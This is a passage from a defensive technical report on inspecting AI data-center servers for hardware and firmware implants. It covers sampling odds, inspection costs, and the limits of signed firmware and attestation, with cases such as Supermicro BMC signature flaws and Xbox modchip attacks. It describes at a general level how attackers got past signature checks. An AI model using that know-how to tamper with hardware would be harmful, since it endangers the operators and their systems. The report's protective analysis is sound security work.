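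Hiding the buyer's identity also helps, because an attacker targeting a particular customer has to know which servers that customer will receive. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *SR-5 Strategies, Tools, and Methods*, which reproduces a US government security control, lists blind purchases and hiding a system's purpose among ways to protect a supply chain. An order for 10,000 AI servers is hard to disguise, but an operator could buy spare parts through an intermediary.

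Once the servers are running, an attacker on the network might restore clean firmware before an inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends random timing and short notice, with inspectors requesting specific chips by unique identifier. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send in a chip chosen by serial number. An operator inspecting its own cluster can leave an attacker less time by cutting a server's power as soon as it selects that server.

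The inspector also has to check that each server is the one on the list. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment alleging that people connected to Supermicro shipped servers to China, then showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. They suggest using serial numbers as a quick check, then verifying the chip's identity cryptographically while it is switched on.

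### Repairs and repeat inspections

A sample taken on delivery can't include parts that arrive later. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 data-center GPUs in which technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the cluster's 80,000 GPUs would need about 360 replacements a year. Replacement power supplies, network adapters and boards would add to that total.

The operator should probably inspect all of these instead of a sample. A technician has to open the server anyway, and a later random sample of 294 would have only a 3% chance of including an implant in one spare part. myctrl.tools' *SR-10 Inspection Of Systems Or Components*, a copy of another US government control, also lists changes in packaging, specifications, factory or seller as reasons to inspect. The supply-chain version, also on myctrl.tools, calls for inspection before use and periodically afterwards, and for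 writing these requirements into suppliers' contracts.

Inspecting the same server twice raises an 80% detection rate to 96% if the misses are independent. They are more likely to be independent if the second inspection uses a different method.

Inspecting a new random sample at intervals gradually raises the chance of finding a small number of implants. If 10 servers carry implants throughout, inspecting 294 servers each quarter with a method that never misses an implant has a 26% chance of finding at least one in the first quarter, 70% within a year and about 95% within two and a half years. If only one server carries an implant, the chance within a year is 11%. An implant could finish stealing model weights long before then.

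The operator could instead avoid repeats until it has inspected every server, which would take eight and a half years at this pace. But an attacker who learned which servers had already been inspected could safely use those. A better compromise is to draw most of each sample from uninspected servers and the rest from the whole cluster. Inspecting 98 servers a month takes the same work as 294 a quarter and leaves shorter gaps between inspections.

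## What would inspection cost for 10,000 servers?

A good flash programmer copies a chip's contents in seconds, so most of the cost of an inspection comes from opening the servers, reassembling them and losing their use in the meantime. Any estimate for 10,000 servers has to combine published figures with assumptions.

### A first estimate

Suppose a technician needs 90 minutes to take a server out of service, open it and reassemble it, plus four minutes for each of 12 flash chips. Each server then takes 138 minutes, and 10,000 servers take 23,000 hours, or 11.5 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. At $75 an hour, including overheads, the labor costs about $1.7 million. All of these inputs are assumptions.

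Suppose the operator CT-scans three boards from each server, at two hours a board. That would take 60,000 machine-hours, or a year's work for 7.5 scanners running 8,000 hours each. Eight scanners at an assumed $500,000 each would cost $4 million.

Two hours per board is optimistic. At the speed of the small-board scans described earlier, a scanner would cover little more than a 5-centimetre square in that time. Scanning three whole boards of 50 by 40 centimetres from every server would take 3.6 million machine-hours at that speed. That would occupy 450 scanners for a year, and the scanners would cost about $225 million to buy.

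### Better figures for the time per server

The total rises to 3.9 hours per server, and wages to $2.9 million, if we use the earlier estimate for a DGX B300 of 27 flash chips and 143 minutes instead of 12 chips and 48 minutes. The earlier estimate assumed five minutes of handling per chip.

The access time is harder to check. NVIDIA's *Motherboard Tray* explains how to remove the main board of an eight-GPU B200 server. The technician labels and unplugs every cable, loosens the screws on two levers, slides the tray out onto a flat surface, undoes four lid screws and lifts out the air baffles. The instructions give no times, but 90 minutes seems enough for removal and reassembly. It is probably not enough if the technician must also reach the chips under the GPUs' heat sinks.

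Factory assembly times give a rough idea of how long that larger job would take. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, workers needed about 100 minutes to assemble one compute tray for the 72-GPU GB300 NVL72 rack. Tom's Hardware gives about two and a half hours for trays of this generation. Each tray holds four GPUs, so two trays match one eight-GPU server. If taking a tray apart takes half as long as assembling it, disassembly and reassembly together take five hours per server at the first figure and seven and a half at the second. An inspector wouldn't have to remove every part, but would lack a production line's practice and tools.

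The newer Vera Rubin trays have no internal cables or hoses, and StorageReview reports that this makes assembly and servicing 18 times faster. NVIDIA gives an assembly time of one minute. These figures probably describe joining finished modules, so an inspector who needs to see under a GPU's cooling plate may save much less time.

| Case | Hours per server | Wages for 10,000 | Basis for the times |
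|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate: 12 chips | 2.3 | $1.7 million | Assumed |
| BIOS and BMC chips only, one hour of access | 1.2 | $0.9 million | Assumed handling and access; calculated read time |
| 27 chips, 90 minutes of access | 3.9 | $2.9 million | Chip count estimated from NVIDIA's inventory; access assumed |
| 27 chips, 5 hours of access | 7.4 | $5.5 million | Assembly time from StorageReview; disassembly assumed |
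| 27 chips, 7.5 hours of access | 9.9 | $7.4 million | Assembly time from Tom's Hardware; disassembly assumed |
| 27 chips, access 18 times faster | 2.7 | $2.0 million | StorageReview's figure for Vera Rubin |

The five-hour case is the most reasonable starting point for estimating the cost of reading every chip in current servers. The wage rate is an assumption, and doubling it would double every total.

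### Wages compared with the price of the cluster and idle GPUs

Exxact, a server seller, has listed an eight-GPU B200 server at $335,087.50, or $3.4 billion for 10,000. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), published on an investment firm's site, uses purchase orders for the newer GB300 racks. The racks cost just under $5 million each, or about $69,000 per GPU, which comes to $5.5 billion for the 80,000 GPUs in 10,000 servers. Large buyers probably pay less. For Vera Rubin, Tom's Hardware reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of $7.8 million a rack, or $8.7 billion for the same number of GPUs. Wages of $5.5 million are about 0.1% of the $5.5 billion GB300 total.

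Lost computing time can easily cost more than wages. The operator has to test each reassembled server before using it again. Google's tests take many hours, according to *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026). *SIGMA* (2025), an account of training AI models on new hardware, reports that validation took an average of about 29 hours per machine in the first of six months and 4.5 hours in the last. With a 4.5-hour test, an inspected server is unavailable for about 12 hours.

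An hour of GPU time can be valued in several ways. Data Gravity's figures for buying, installing and hosting a rack over five years work out to about $2.31 per GPU-hour, whether or not the GPU is busy. DataPacket's *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)* lists a whole server from $40,228 a month, or $6.89 per GPU-hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 an hour for a B300 on 28 November.

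| Value of a GPU-hour | All 80,000 GPUs idle for one day | Every server out for 12 hours in turn |
|---|---|---|
| $2.31 (cost of owning it) | $4.4 million | $2.2 million |
| $6.89 (monthly server rental) | $13.2 million | $6.5 million |
| $10.85 (implied rental price) | $20.8 million | $10.3 million |

With the 29-hour test, the figures in the last column would roughly triple. The highest price may overstate the loss, because The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. Even so, at any of these prices, keeping the whole cluster idle for two days would cost more than the wages for the entire inspection.

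The operator can avoid most of this by inspecting a few servers at a time. Opening all 10,000 within a year means opening about 27 a day. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure about every 30 minutes. At that rate, the 80,000 GPUs in these servers would have about 38 failures a day, so the operator must already be able to handle interruptions on this scale.

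Timing still matters because, according to Wen and colleagues, one failed machine often halts a whole training job and leaves thousands of other processors idle. The operator should take servers out between jobs or replace them with spares. If each server is away for 24 hours, 27 spares would cover the program. They would cost about $15 million at the GB300 price but would remain useful afterwards.

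Some servers will need to be opened for repairs anyway. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates between 2% and 5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If those rates refer to servers, a cluster of 10,000 would have 200 to 500 failures a month. Reading the flash during a repair saves much of the access time, although some repairs, such as reseating a cable, don't require opening every tray. Inspecting servers only when they are repaired can't replace random sampling, because nothing suggests that servers with implants break more often.

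### Damage, warranties and cooling plates

Removing every heat sink means handling 80,000 GPU modules. Data Gravity values the 72 modules in a rack at about $3.4 million, or $47,000 each. Replacing 118 ruined modules, about one in 680, would cost as much as the wages. If technicians ruined one in 1,000, an assumed rate, replacements would cost $3.8 million.

Ordinary assembly mistakes would cost less. An NVIDIA executive told Fast Company Middle East that a worker has a 95% chance of assembling a Vera Rubin tray correctly the first time. If 5% of the inspected servers needed a second attempt, with five more hours of work and another 4.5-hour test on each, the wages and lost rental value would come to less than $500,000 in total. Better diagnosis would also shorten repairs. In Google's trial, an AI system that identifies faulty parts reduced the average repair time of H100 servers by 18%.

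Real damage takes longer to fix because the operator may have to wait for the vendor. *SIGMA* names outside servicing schedules as the main limit on repair times. A week's wait costs about $9,300 per server at DataPacket's price, which is much less than the cost of a new GPU module.

Liquid cooling makes the work harder. Lenovo's *Front B200 GPU cold plate module replacement (trained technician only)* restricts cooling plate removal to Lenovo-certified technicians. Lenovo's tool list includes a torque screwdriver, special service kits and new thermal pads. For a liquid-cooled GB200 board, Lenovo also calls for alignment jigs and a carrier that protects the water loop. Assuming new thermal material costs $25 per GPU, the cluster would need $2 million worth. The bigger risk is a leak or a badly fitted plate that lets a GPU overheat.

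Losing the warranty could cost far more than the inspection. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* covers replacing power supplies, power shelf management modules and cache drives, but gives no procedure for opening a compute board. The manual for the eight-GPU B200 does cover removing the motherboard tray and network cards. Supermicro sells the *GPU SuperServer SYS-422GS-NB3RT-ALC*, a liquid-cooled server with eight B300 GPUs, only as part of a complete rack with onsite service. An operator who opens such machines without the vendor's agreement could face a dispute over every later fault.

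Without a warranty, the roughly 360 replacement GPUs that the cluster needs each year would cost $17 million, or $51 million over a typical three-year warranty term. That is nine times the wages, before counting any other parts. Some buyers have less to lose because, according to Tom's Hardware, many quoted rack prices don't include a proper warranty. The operator should settle inspection rights in the purchase contract, while it can still choose another supplier. Paying the vendor's certified technicians to open the servers might also protect the warranty, but the operator's inspectors should watch the work and make the dumps themselves.

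### Factory, depot or data center?

Inspecting at the factory, before workers attach the heat sinks, would avoid most of the time needed to reach the chips and boards. Reading 27 chips per server would cost about $1.8 million in wages across the 10,000 servers, and the servers would go through the normal factory tests afterward anyway. Inspectors could also photograph boards that become hard to see later.

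Reading flash chips as fast as factories assemble servers would be difficult. Tom's Hardware reports that robots can assemble a Vera Rubin tray within five minutes. If two trays have as many flash chips as one B300 server, reading those chips by hand takes 143 minutes, so each production line would need about 14 inspection benches to keep up. Photographing the boards is much easier to fit into production. Factories can also use in-circuit testing, which measures electrical values at many points on a board. Mehta and colleagues price the equipment at $20,000 or more, and warn that it misses implants that don't affect the points it measures.

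A depot run by the operator gives the inspectors more independence and lets them catch tampering that happened during shipping. It also has room for an X-ray machine. But liquid-cooled racks are awkward to take apart there. Lenovo assembles its racks at the factory and tests them again as complete units, so customers can install them directly. Opening the trays at a depot would undo some of that work, and the operator would have to repeat the tests.

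Waiting at the depot may cost more than the inspection. Suppose servers arrive in batches of 500 and 46 technicians take two weeks to inspect each batch. If servers leave as they are finished, the average wait is a week. At $2.31 per GPU-hour, a week's wait costs $31 million across 10,000 servers, almost six times the wages. Twice as many technicians would halve the wait without increasing the total hours of work. The wait costs little if the data center isn't ready for the servers, for example because it still lacks power.

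In a running data center, inspectors can also find implants that arrived during installation, through repairs or over the network. Slides from the Hot Chips conference show that cables and coolant lines in GB200 and GB300 racks connect at the back without manual alignment. A technician should therefore be able to slide out a tray and take it to a bench. Lenovo's *Install a compute tray to the rack* requires a trained technician and warns against having several trays open at once because the rack could tip over.

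Rack-scale systems can also increase the computing time lost with each removal. The 72 GPUs in an NVL72 work as one unit, so if the software can't continue without a tray, removing that tray's four GPUs also idles the other 68, which would multiply the lost computing time by 18. The operator could reduce the loss by inspecting all the trays in a rack during one shutdown.

| Place | Wages to read 27 chips per server | Main additional cost | Tampering after the inspection |
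|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, before heat sinks go on | $1.8 million | Extra benches and possible production delays | Shipping, installation, repairs, network attacks |
| Receiving depot | $5.5 million | Waiting and repeated tests | Installation, repairs, network attacks |
| Running data center | $5.5 million | Lost computing time | Later repairs and network attacks |

A factory inspection is most useful for collecting reference photographs and checking boards that will later be covered, but it can't replace a check on arrival.

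### Comparing the options

The remaining inputs cover analysis, photography, CT and teardown:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's time | $150 an hour | Assumed |
| Firmware analysis for 27 chips | 81 distinct sets of code at 40 hours each; 100 false alarms at 8 hours each | Assumed |
| Tools for reading flash | $1,500 for each of 37 technicians | Assumed |
| Photography | 90 minutes of access and 30 minutes of photography per main board | Assumed |
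| Checking flagged parts | 20 parts per board at 5 minutes each | Assumed; the part count follows from a 0.5% error rate on 4,000 parts |
| Inspection cameras and software | Ten stations at $12,000 each | Price from Mehta and colleagues; number assumed |
| CT of 294 servers | One $500,000 scanner; three boards per server; for each board, 2 hours of scanning, 1 of handling and 2 of analysis | Assumed |
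| Teardown | $1 million of laboratory work and a $500,000 server, three times | Laboratory cost assumed within FitzPatrick's range; server price assumed |

Photographing the boards costs $4.1 million as a separate job, but only $3 million if the servers are already open for flash read-out. The largest item is $2.5 million for analysts to check flagged parts, so better software would save more than cheaper cameras.

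CT scanning and teardown cover too few servers to find a rare implant reliably. With 294 CT scans, there is a 95% chance of finding an implant that is in about 1% of the cluster's servers. With three teardowns, the implant would have to be in about 63% of the servers for the same chance. Teardown is therefore mainly a check on the design and on tampering with whole production runs.

Reading all 27 chips, photographing every main board, scanning 294 servers and taking three apart would together cost about $17 million, plus $7 million in lost server time. The total is about 0.4% of the $5.5 billion price. It doesn't include damage, waiting at a depot or loss of warranty, any of which could add millions. The table is based on DataPacket's price for lost time and an assumed 4.5-hour test after reassembly.

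| Option | Direct cost | Lost server time | Altered flash contents | Replaced flash chip | Added part | Altered circuitry inside a chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read BIOS and BMC flash on all servers | $1.1 million | $3.1 million | Found in those chips | Sometimes found | Found only if it changes stored data | Not found |
| Read all 27 flash chips on all servers | $8.2 million | $6.5 million | Found, except in parts with internal flash | Sometimes found | Found only if it changes stored data | Not found |
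| Photograph the main board of all servers | $4.1 million | $3.6 million | Not found | Found if its appearance differs | Found if visible and different from the reference | Not found |
| CT of selected areas in 294 servers | $0.9 million | $0.2 million | Not found | Often found if its interior differs | Often found if the scan covers it | Not found |
| Teardown of three servers | $4.5 million | Included in the cost of replacing them | Found if readable | Usually found | Usually found | Sometimes found with microscopy and a trusted design |

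## What does inspection add when firmware is signed and attested?

Many of the attacks described so far work because part of the server accepts code or data without checking where it came from. Cryptographic signatures can add that check. The firmware's maker computes a hash of the code and signs it with a private key, and the device verifies the signature with a stored public key before running the code. If an attacker changes even one byte, verification fails and the device should refuse to start. An operator can also collect attestations, which are signed statements of what each machine has loaded, from all 10,000 servers every day without opening any of them. Inspection is therefore worth paying for only if it finds things these checks miss.

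### Cryptography first or inspection first?

Harrison and colleagues argue that designers should protect a board with cryptography first and use inspection to fill the gaps. A processor can use cryptography with other processors, with the flash and memory that hold its code and data, and across digital links. Two chips can prove their identities to each other and then encrypt everything they exchange. Push-buttons, power regulators and analog sensors can't run a cryptographic protocol, so they can't be protected this way.

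The main attraction is that the protection doesn't depend on what an implant looks like. If a wire carries encrypted and authenticated data, a device on that wire can't read the data or change it unnoticed, even if the device is tiny and buried between the board's layers. Smaller or better-hidden implants are harder to find by inspection. Harrison and colleagues also argue that a server needs signature checks anyway to stop remote attackers, that commercial chips already support them, and that they keep working after the server goes into service.

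The argument assumes that the chips are genuine and behave as their makers describe. Harrison and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for most owners. They would use cryptography even against a hostile state that might alter chips, because it forces the attacker to tamper with a chip instead of the board, which is an easier target.

Mehta and colleagues give visual inspection the leading role. They point out that electronics companies contract out so many manufacturing steps that an attacker has many chances to alter a board. An altered board is also much harder to fix than bad software once it is in use. One of their examples is a 2010 conviction over cloned Cisco network parts that would have carried information about US troops in Iraq. Harrison and colleagues would counter such clones by making each part prove its identity, which a clone can't do without the genuine part's secret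 key. This works for a network card but not for a part as simple as a resistor, which can't store a key.

The two groups disagree mostly about priorities, since Harrison and colleagues also list attacks that cryptography can't stop. The table combines their list with cases from earlier sections.

| Attack | Signature checks and attestation | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Altered code in flash | Stop it or reveal it, if they work correctly | Flash read-out finds it |
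| Altered settings in flash | Often don't cover settings, because the owner has to be able to edit them | Flash read-out finds it if an analyst examines the settings |
| Part wired to a console or debug port | Don't stop it unless the port demands a password or key | Photographs or a component audit can find it |
| Part that damages the server or cuts its power | Don't stop it | Photographs, X-rays or electrical tests can find it |
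| Hidden microphone or location tracker | Don't stop it | Photographs or X-rays can find it |
| Malicious release that the vendor has signed | Accept it | Comparison with the vendor's release misses it too |
| Altered circuitry inside a chip | Don't stop it, and the chip may be able to defeat them | Only microscopy is likely to find it |

Parts planted to make a server fail are a bigger concern in an AI cluster than in an ordinary data center, because one failed server can halt a whole training job. A rival could use them to slow a company down, even if the parts never touched any data. Servers containing them would pass every signature check until they failed.

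### What happened with game consoles

Harrison and colleagues reviewed more than 50 attacks on circuit boards and concluded that good design and careful implementation would have prevented most of them. Some of their best evidence comes from video game consoles. Console makers want to stop owners from running copied games, but owners have the machine at home and can spend months attacking it with a soldering iron. Many added small circuits called modchips to bypass the protection.

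Microsoft's original Xbox sent a secret key across the circuit board unencrypted, because Microsoft assumed that the connection was too fast for amateurs to record. Hackers recorded the key, then discovered that a programming mistake had made one of the startup checks useless. Microsoft replaced that check with one based on an unsuitable hash function. Hackers could alter the program without changing its hash, so they got past the new check too.

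The Xbox 360 had a much better design, but hackers still broke in. Some used precisely timed electrical disturbances to make the processor accept a program that had failed its check. Microsoft fixed these problems in the last version of the hardware, which experts widely consider secure against physical attack. Harrison and colleagues know of no working modchip attacks on the latest consoles.

This is good evidence that cryptography can protect a board even from somebody who owns it, which no inspection on delivery could do. But Microsoft needed two generations of consoles to achieve this, even though it controlled the whole design. An AI server combines processors, a BMC, GPUs and network cards from several companies, each with its own startup checks. An operator should expect some of those checks to contain mistakes at any time.

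### Flaws in Supermicro's signature checks

In 2025, researchers found several such mistakes in BMCs from Supermicro. Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) examines a flaw that NVIDIA's security researchers had found and Supermicro had patched that January. The flaw let someone with administrator access make the BMC accept malicious firmware and store it permanently. The signature algorithm was sound, but the software that used it could misidentify which data the signature covered. Binarly, which sells firmware-scanning tools, searched its collection of Supermicro firmware and found hundreds of products affected by this flaw or two related ones.

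*Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) showed that a malicious update could still pass the patched check. Ivanov also found a similar flaw in a newer Supermicro board documented as having a root of trust for the BMC. Malicious firmware still ran on it because, at startup, the BMC verified only the first programs it loaded, not the core of its operating system. The board also accepted older firmware versions, as HPE's iLO 4 did.

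On another board, Binarly's researchers rewrote the BMC's flash chip with an external programmer, and the BMC ran the untrusted firmware. The BMC's processor supported a root of trust, but Supermicro had apparently not switched it on.

Binarly benefits when customers worry about firmware, but Supermicro confirmed both flaws that Ivanov described. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency that lists no exploitation of the first flaw. The agency made it four days after the flaw became public, so it is weak evidence about later exploitation.

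These flaws are a strong argument for reading flash chips externally even when the firmware is signed. In each case the malicious code would sit in the BMC's flash, where a comparison with a golden image should reveal it. The inspector should compare each region's hash with that of the golden image, not just run the vendor's signature check on the dump, since that check could repeat the BMC's mistake. The dump can also be checked against the server's attestation. If a server attests to genuine firmware while its flash contains something else, the operator can no longer rely on attestation from any server of that model.

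The random sample of 294 servers calculated earlier would probably catch an attacker who used such a flaw widely, though not one who altered only a few servers. At the earlier rates, reading the BIOS and BMC chips of the sampled servers would cost about $26,000 in wages and $91,000 in lost server time.

An inspector can also use an external programmer to find other boards with an inactive root of trust. The inspector changes a few harmless bytes in the signed part of a spare server's firmware, writes the result to the flash chip, and sees whether the server starts. If it does, the signature check is off or broken. Vendors usually configure every board of a model in the same way, so the operator could learn a lot about the whole cluster by testing a few boards from each batch. Comparing dumps wouldn't reveal this problem, because a server with its checks switched off can still have clean firmware.

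The counterfeit Cisco switches described earlier are another case in which a signature check failed and inspection showed why.

### When the attacker can touch the server

TEE.fail and Battering RAM, memory-interposer attacks from 2025, showed that someone with physical access to a server can undermine the attestation of its protected computing features. An inspector can look for such an interposer by removing the memory modules and checking their slots, which adds little work once the server is open.

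AI chip makers generally don't promise to resist attacks of this kind. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states, notes that their commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. It also explains that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on a protected mode of the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code. An attacker who defeats that mode may also be able to defeat the GPU's protection. Reliable attestation in such a system therefore depends on guards, cameras and inspections to keep attackers away from the hardware.

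Security features can also hinder inspection. Harrison and colleagues recommend encrypting sensitive data before it leaves a chip. If each device encrypts its flash with its own key, every dump will look different and the inspector can't compare them. They also suggest preventing others from copying a board's design by covering it with a thick layer of black epoxy containing material that blocks X-rays, which would also hide an implant. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to detect tampering and perhaps erase their secrets in response, which an inspector could trigger by accident. A buyer who wants both these protections and inspection should ask the vendor how to inspect the hardware safely, and preferably inspect it before loading any secrets.

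### How Apple checks its own AI servers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop, is the best-documented case of a company using cryptography and inspection together on a large scale. Apple builds the servers around its own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* and a June 2026 audit report by the accounting firm EY describe the process:

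1. At the factory, Apple makes an inventory of each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them. It then seals the server and activates a switch that detects opening.
2. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources. An observer from outside Apple monitors the process.
3. A software toolkit runs five checks on every server, and a server that fails any of them doesn't get a certificate.
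4. Members of three separate Apple teams have to take part before Apple's offline system issues certificates. One session may cover thousands of servers.
5. A user's device sends data only to servers that have a valid certificate and attest to software in Apple's public log.

This is much more systematic than the photography that Apple's staff reportedly did in 2016. The most useful feature is probably that a server gets a certificate only after it passes inspection. In many organizations, an uninspected server would work once a technician plugged it in, but in Apple's system it would have no certificate, so users' devices would not send it anything. The operator of the 10,000-server cluster could do something similar by giving the keys that decrypt model weights only to servers that had passed inspection.

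Apple says this process makes a large-scale hardware attack very expensive and likely to be discovered, but that smaller and more sophisticated attacks might avoid detection. To limit the damage from those attacks, Apple hides who sent each request and encrypts the request for only a small group of servers. An attacker who controls one server can then read a small share of requests, but can't choose which users they come from.

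That second line of defense works less well for protecting model weights, because one compromised server in an AI cluster might expose a complete model, while one compromised Apple server exposes only a small fraction of users' requests. An AI company would therefore need to detect small attacks more reliably than Apple does, or split each model so that no single server holds all of it.

### What the audit covers

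EY concluded that Apple's controls over this process were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. EY's *2025 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report*, signed in February 2026, reached the same conclusion for the year to July 2025. Together, the reports cover 21 consecutive months, and both refer to five checks per server.

In both audits, EY didn't evaluate physical security at the buildings run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC that house some of Apple's servers. Apple instead reviews those companies' own audit reports once a year. EY also gave no opinion on Apple's wider cybersecurity program, and it warned that controls can fail against persistent attackers with advanced technical means. Each report opens with a notice that outsiders may not rely on it.

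An audit like this is good evidence that Apple follows its procedures. It is weaker evidence that the procedures would find a well-made implant, because neither report describes a test in which someone hid one in a server to see whether Apple's staff would notice it.

Apple's post and the two audit reports also omit how many servers Apple has checked, how many failed, and whether any failure turned out to be tampering, so an outsider can't estimate a detection rate. They also don't specify whether Apple uses X-rays, what it compares the factory images with, or whether it opens servers again on arrival.

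### Apple's servers at Google

In 2026, Apple began running some of these requests on Google Cloud, using servers with NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two protections against supply-chain attacks. Apple keeps a ledger of every Google server in the system, and whoever adds an entry can't later alter or delete it. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.

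Requiring two vendors forces an attacker who can forge statements from one company's chip to defeat the other company's as well. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same idea to the links between data centers, following an NSA principle called the "Rule of Two". They require two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. Using two vendors helps less against an attack that works on both vendors' chips in the same way.

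The ledger lists the machines that belong to the system, so a smuggled or counterfeit server should stand out, but it can't show whether someone has added a part to a listed machine. Apple's announcement doesn't mention photographing components, opening servers or having an outside observer at Google's sites. Google may well do some of this, but Apple describes the hardware protection there almost entirely in terms of cryptography.

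The difference probably reflects who makes the hardware. Apple designs its own servers, so it has the design files and can send staff to the factory. It has much less control over a server that combines parts from Google, NVIDIA and Intel. Most AI companies also buy NVIDIA hardware, so their position is closer to Apple's in Google's data centers than in its own.

### What current guidance asks for

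American government guidance for AI data centers covers little about physical inspection so far. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the standards institute NIST, warn that nation-states target servers and AI chips to install backdoors. They rank firmware tampering among the most serious threats to these sites and discuss BMCs specifically. But they leave supply-chain security to a separate project, and their proposed solutions don't include opening servers, reading flash chips or X-raying boards.

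The draft recommends hardware roots of trust instead, calling them "effective against hardware and firmware attacks". That claim is too broad. A root of trust can stop altered firmware, but the one on Ivanov's Supermicro board failed to do so, and no root of trust can detect a part that only cuts the power. The draft was open for comment until late September 2026, so the final version may be more cautious.

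An earlier guide, NIST (2022), does deal with hardware tampering, and shows buyers how to check that the components inside a new laptop or server are genuine. The vendor stores information about the components on the device, and the buyer validates it with software. This should catch a swapped drive or network card cheaply on every machine. But software can list only parts that identify themselves to it, and an interposer like Hudson's doesn't need to do so.

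The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is much more demanding. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from the RAND Corporation's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* for protection that could plausibly stop an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft is non-binding and comes from a non-profit task force. Its acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief.

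Most of the draft's hardware requirements are cryptographic. AI chips should accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, keep their memory closed to the rest of the server and encrypt the data they send each other. Thiergart and colleagues warn that buyers have to ask for such features while vendors are still designing the chips, because the features take years to develop. But the draft also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, and names X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests as suitable methods.

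The draft also tells buyers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. The tests should confirm that the rest of the server can't read the chip's protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A similar test on BMCs would have exposed the Supermicro board with the inactive root of trust, but the draft includes this testing only for AI chips.

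The draft's inspection requirement builds on a US government control that leaves a blank for how often to inspect. The draft doesn't fill in that blank, and it doesn't set a sample size or a minimum detection rate. An operator that X-rayed three of its 10,000 servers a year could plausibly claim to comply, but if 100 of the servers carried implants, the chance of X-raying at least one of them would be only about 3%.
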